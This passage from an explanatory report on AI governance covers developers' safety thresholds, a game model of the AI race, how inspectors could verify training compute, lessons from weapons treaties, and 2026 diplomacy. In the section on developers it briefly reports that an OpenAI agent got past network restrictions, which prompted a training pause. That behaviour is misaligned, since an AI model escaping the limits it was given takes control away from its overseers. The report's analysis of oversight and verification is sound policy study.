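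If people can reverse or compensate for a harm, the burden of proof can stay with the regulator or the complainant. A threshold for computing power would spare most small developers from having to prove that harmless systems lack dangerous abilities. An efficient developer could still build a dangerous model below that threshold, so the regulator would also need the power to designate individual models, as the European Commission can.

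## Whether limits would hold among rival companies and states

Companies and governments may abandon even a precise limit when keeping it puts them at a disadvantage. Several AI companies set limits for themselves before any law did, and in 2026 two of them had to decide whether to keep those limits.

### What developers did at their own thresholds

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading companies overtake one another every few months, so a promise to pause only with such a lead may never apply.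 The policy allowed Anthropic's board to amend it, so the change was not a breach. The old promise had also had an exception since October 2024, under a footnote that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor was passing the same threshold without equivalent ones.

OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development when a model reaches a critical level of cyberattack skill. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached that level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September and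 began releasing it to selected organisations two days later. The released version refuses advanced cyberattack requests, and only a small group of testers may use its full abilities.

At first OpenAI did more than its framework required, pausing some work when it had only a suspicion. But by the time it classed Astra as Critical, the large training run had restarted. The framework permits this if OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and leaves OpenAI to judge whether it has. Outsiders can see that the company slowed down but can't tell whether it kept to its limit. OpenAI had also announced in August that it would rewrite its safety rules, as Axios reported, so the standard may have been changing as Astra approached it.

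OpenAI has also stopped work when no threshold required it to. After one of its agents got past network restrictions on 20 September, the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI lost money and time through these decisions, but it had a successor on the market by 17 November.

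*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the written policies of 12 developers for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. It used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so technical difficulty explains only part of the low scores.

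Most of the companies kept discretion over the most important decisions. They used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" about steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final say. Several measured their risk against their competitors', which would let the whole industry lower its standards together without any company breaking a promise. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. The scores measure what companies promised, not what they did, and they predate the events of 2026. But Anthropic's revision and OpenAI's handling of Astra both fit the pattern.

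California's law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that what would count as a violation remains unclear. The fines also give companies a reason to promise little in their frameworks.

### The race as a game

Companies justify their escape clauses by pointing to their rivals, and governments make the same argument about each other. A simple game illustrates the argument. Two sides each choose between restraint and racing. Both do best if both hold back. Racing alone is second best, because it brings a lead but also the danger. If both race, they face the danger and neither gets a lead. The worst result is to hold back while the other side races. The table gives one side's result for each combination, using illustrative numbers.

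| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be one side's estimate of the chance that the other will hold back. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better only if *p* is above two thirds. Although both sides want the same outcome, each will race if it thinks the other is only 60 per cent likely to hold back.

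If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone can't solve it. A government that shares Miotti's view that nobody could control superintelligence will think it is playing the first game, while one that trusts its engineers to control it may think it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

Verification changes the payoffs in both games. Suppose inspectors have some chance of detecting cheating early enough for the other side to start racing too, so that both end up with 2. This reduces both what a side gains by cheating and what it loses if the other side cheats. The next table shows how confident a side must be that the other will hold back before holding back is worthwhile.

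| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Confidence needed if racing alone is worth 3 | Confidence needed if racing alone is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | No confidence is enough |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 18% | 22% |

When each government can reliably check on the other, the two games become almost the same. Two governments could therefore find the same agreement worthwhile even if they disagree about whether anyone could control superintelligence. In this model, though, verification helps only if inspectors discover a violation before the violator gains a decisive lead.

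Restraint is harder to sustain among many competitors. If a company is 90 per cent sure that each of five rivals will hold back, and the rivals decide independently, the chance that all five will do so is only about 59 per cent. A government can inspect all the companies in its own country and punish any that cheat, but no authority has that power over the United States and China.

The American government still describes its relationship with China mainly as a race. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was to keep American laboratories in the lead (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Trying to stay ahead is sensible if China won't restrain its own AI development, but it also gives China a reason not to.

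### What inspectors could check about AI training

Hardware is the easiest thing to verify. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022, performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second during training. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would need about 29,000 of them running for 100 days and would draw around 40 megawatts, as much electricity as some 30,000 American homes use. A government would struggle to hide such a site from satellites, or to buy that many chips without leaving sales records.

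Inspectors would then need to know what the chips at a declared site were doing. In the 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and that the developer keep a record of the data and settings used. Inspectors could repeat a short stretch of the training and see whether they got the same snapshot. A developer who had lied about the run would find it very hard to produce a false record that passed this check.

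Random checks can be quite effective. If a company secretly devoted 5 per cent of a data centre's chip time to a forbidden run, each check would have a 5 per cent chance of landing on it, and 60 checks would have a chance of 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent, of finding it. Inspectors would need access to valuable secrets, so the two sides would probably want to run the checks on machines that neither controls alone.

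None of this works at a site that inspectors don't know about, and such sites will become easier to hide. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, then in two years a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with about 3,200 of the same chips, which would fit in an ordinary industrial building and use less than 5 megawatts. Export controls may also make verification harder. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own. Outsiders know much less about a separate Chinese supply chain than about sales by Nvidia and TSMC.

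Verifying how much computation a country uses would not reveal everything an agreement might cover. The same chips can train a model, run it for customers or let it do AI research. Inspectors enforcing a limit on recursive self-improvement would therefore need to check what the chips are being used for as well as the hardware itself, and they still could not detect a new idea that exists only in a researcher's head.

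### Three weapons treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material in the other member states to make sure nobody diverts it to weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today nine do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined, violated it and later withdrew. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected sites until defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed it. Inspectors had been much better at checking what Iraq declared than at finding secret work, and the agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity.

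The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, but Russia did not admit the breach until 1992. Governments later spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets.

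The Chemical Weapons Convention is the strictest of the three. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites, and its members have destroyed every stockpile they declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators found that its forces used sarin in 2017. Any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but none has ever done so, and the power is of little use if governments think using it is too provocative.

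AI has something in common with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Large training runs need scarce equipment, as nuclear weapons do. Private companies do most of the work on AI, and the chemical treaty shows that inspectors can enter private plants without ruining their owners. AI research most resembles biology in being hard to judge from the outside, because the same laboratory and experiment can serve a harmless or a forbidden purpose. As training becomes cheaper, a limit on AI will come to depend on the kind of evidence that the biological convention failed to provide.

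The biggest difference is how much damage one breach does. The Soviet programme was enormous, but it never led to a biological war, and the convention survived it. Treaties of this kind reduce the number of violators without eliminating them. That would be good enough for a ban on social scoring, and probably for a ban on autonomous weapons, but not for a ban on superintelligence if a single violator could cause irreversible harm. Taking 17 years to confirm a violation would also be far too slow for a technology whose leading models change every few months.

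### The diplomacy of 2026

Governments showed little interest in common limits on AI in early 2026. At an AI summit in Delhi that February, 86 countries signed a declaration with no concrete commitments to regulate AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The United States signed it, but the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

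The July break-in at Hugging Face changed the tone. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published a call for AI to remain under human direction, oversight and control. In the text on the Finnish president's website, they ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses a capability threshold. Twenty-two leaders signed at first, representing 20 states and the European Commission. By the eve of the Bridgetown summit in November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to the UN envoy quoted in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

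The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, and the call is not binding and doesn't specify the thresholds (Hindustan Times, 2026). The day after the call was published, Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

A week later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. In October, about 400 scientists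 from 34 countries, including Bengio, argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. They called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They also wanted developers to keep new frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first.

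The United States and China have made more progress together than Trump's speech might suggest. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November. They also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Sharing methods would help prepare for verification, but it would not let either country inspect the other.

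After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account was vaguer. Xi had urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent.

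Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together in Paris on 9 November to sign the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), developers promised to disclose the known risks of their models, let qualified outsiders evaluate them and create ways to shut them down. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed, but the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French group that helped organise the *Global Call*, thought the document was too weak.

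At the last big meeting of the autumn, held in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). His envoy had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, and that the summit would not negotiate an agreement or discuss military AI. The framework would instead help countries build their own safety institutions. Low-income countries need that help, since they have six teams for responding to computer security incidents, while rich countries have about 500. But a country can prepare well for incidents without limiting the companies whose models cause them.

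As of early December, no agreement meets the *Global Call*'s demand for enforced red lines by the end of 2026. The Shenzhen understanding comes closest to a red line because it identifies something AI must never do, but the two governments have not published any way to check it. The Paris Call provides for outside testing, but its signatories accepted duties to test, report and shut down rather than prohibitions. Guterres's request at Bridgetown is a step towards the negotiations the organisers had planned for, but governments still have to act on it. Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, though even an ambitious agreement there could hardly be in operation by the end of the month.

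### Countries without a frontier developer

Most of the governments that signed these calls don't host a company that trains the most advanced models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 of them, counting the EU as one. It reviews their laws and policies as of 30 July 2026 for four kinds of provision: duties to assess large-scale risks, independent evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents.

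Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of all provisions were legally binding. Outside the EU, none of the 20 legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Several had created bodies to test AI, but almost none of those bodies could act on their findings. Three quarters of the binding laws and regulations didn't define general-purpose AI. The most careful definitions were in guidance and strategy papers, which had the least legal effect.

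Nearly four times as many of the prohibitions concerned what someone does with an AI system as what the system can do. Governments usually enforce limits on use only after someone has done harm. The red lines that supporters of the *Global Call* consider most urgent, against self-replication and uncontrolled self-improvement, need rules that apply to developers earlier. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many gaps in their own laws without waiting for an international agreement on which abilities to prohibit.

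A country can't license or tax a foreign developer, but it can bar the developer from its market. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that market access should depend on accepting the Paris Call's principles, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Aguirre has also called for countries to exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. In the game described above, such exclusion would make racing alone less profitable even if the American and Chinese governments did nothing.

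How far such pressure reaches depends on what the rule requires. If a country requires only documents, a company can prepare them for that market and sell an unchanged model everywhere. If it requires changes to the model, the company may find it cheaper to make one safe version for the whole world, and some researchers expect the EU's code of practice to have this effect. The company could also withdraw from the market, which is more likely if the country is small or acts alone. A market rule shared by several countries would not stop a company from building a dangerous model for its own use, or a government from building one in secret.
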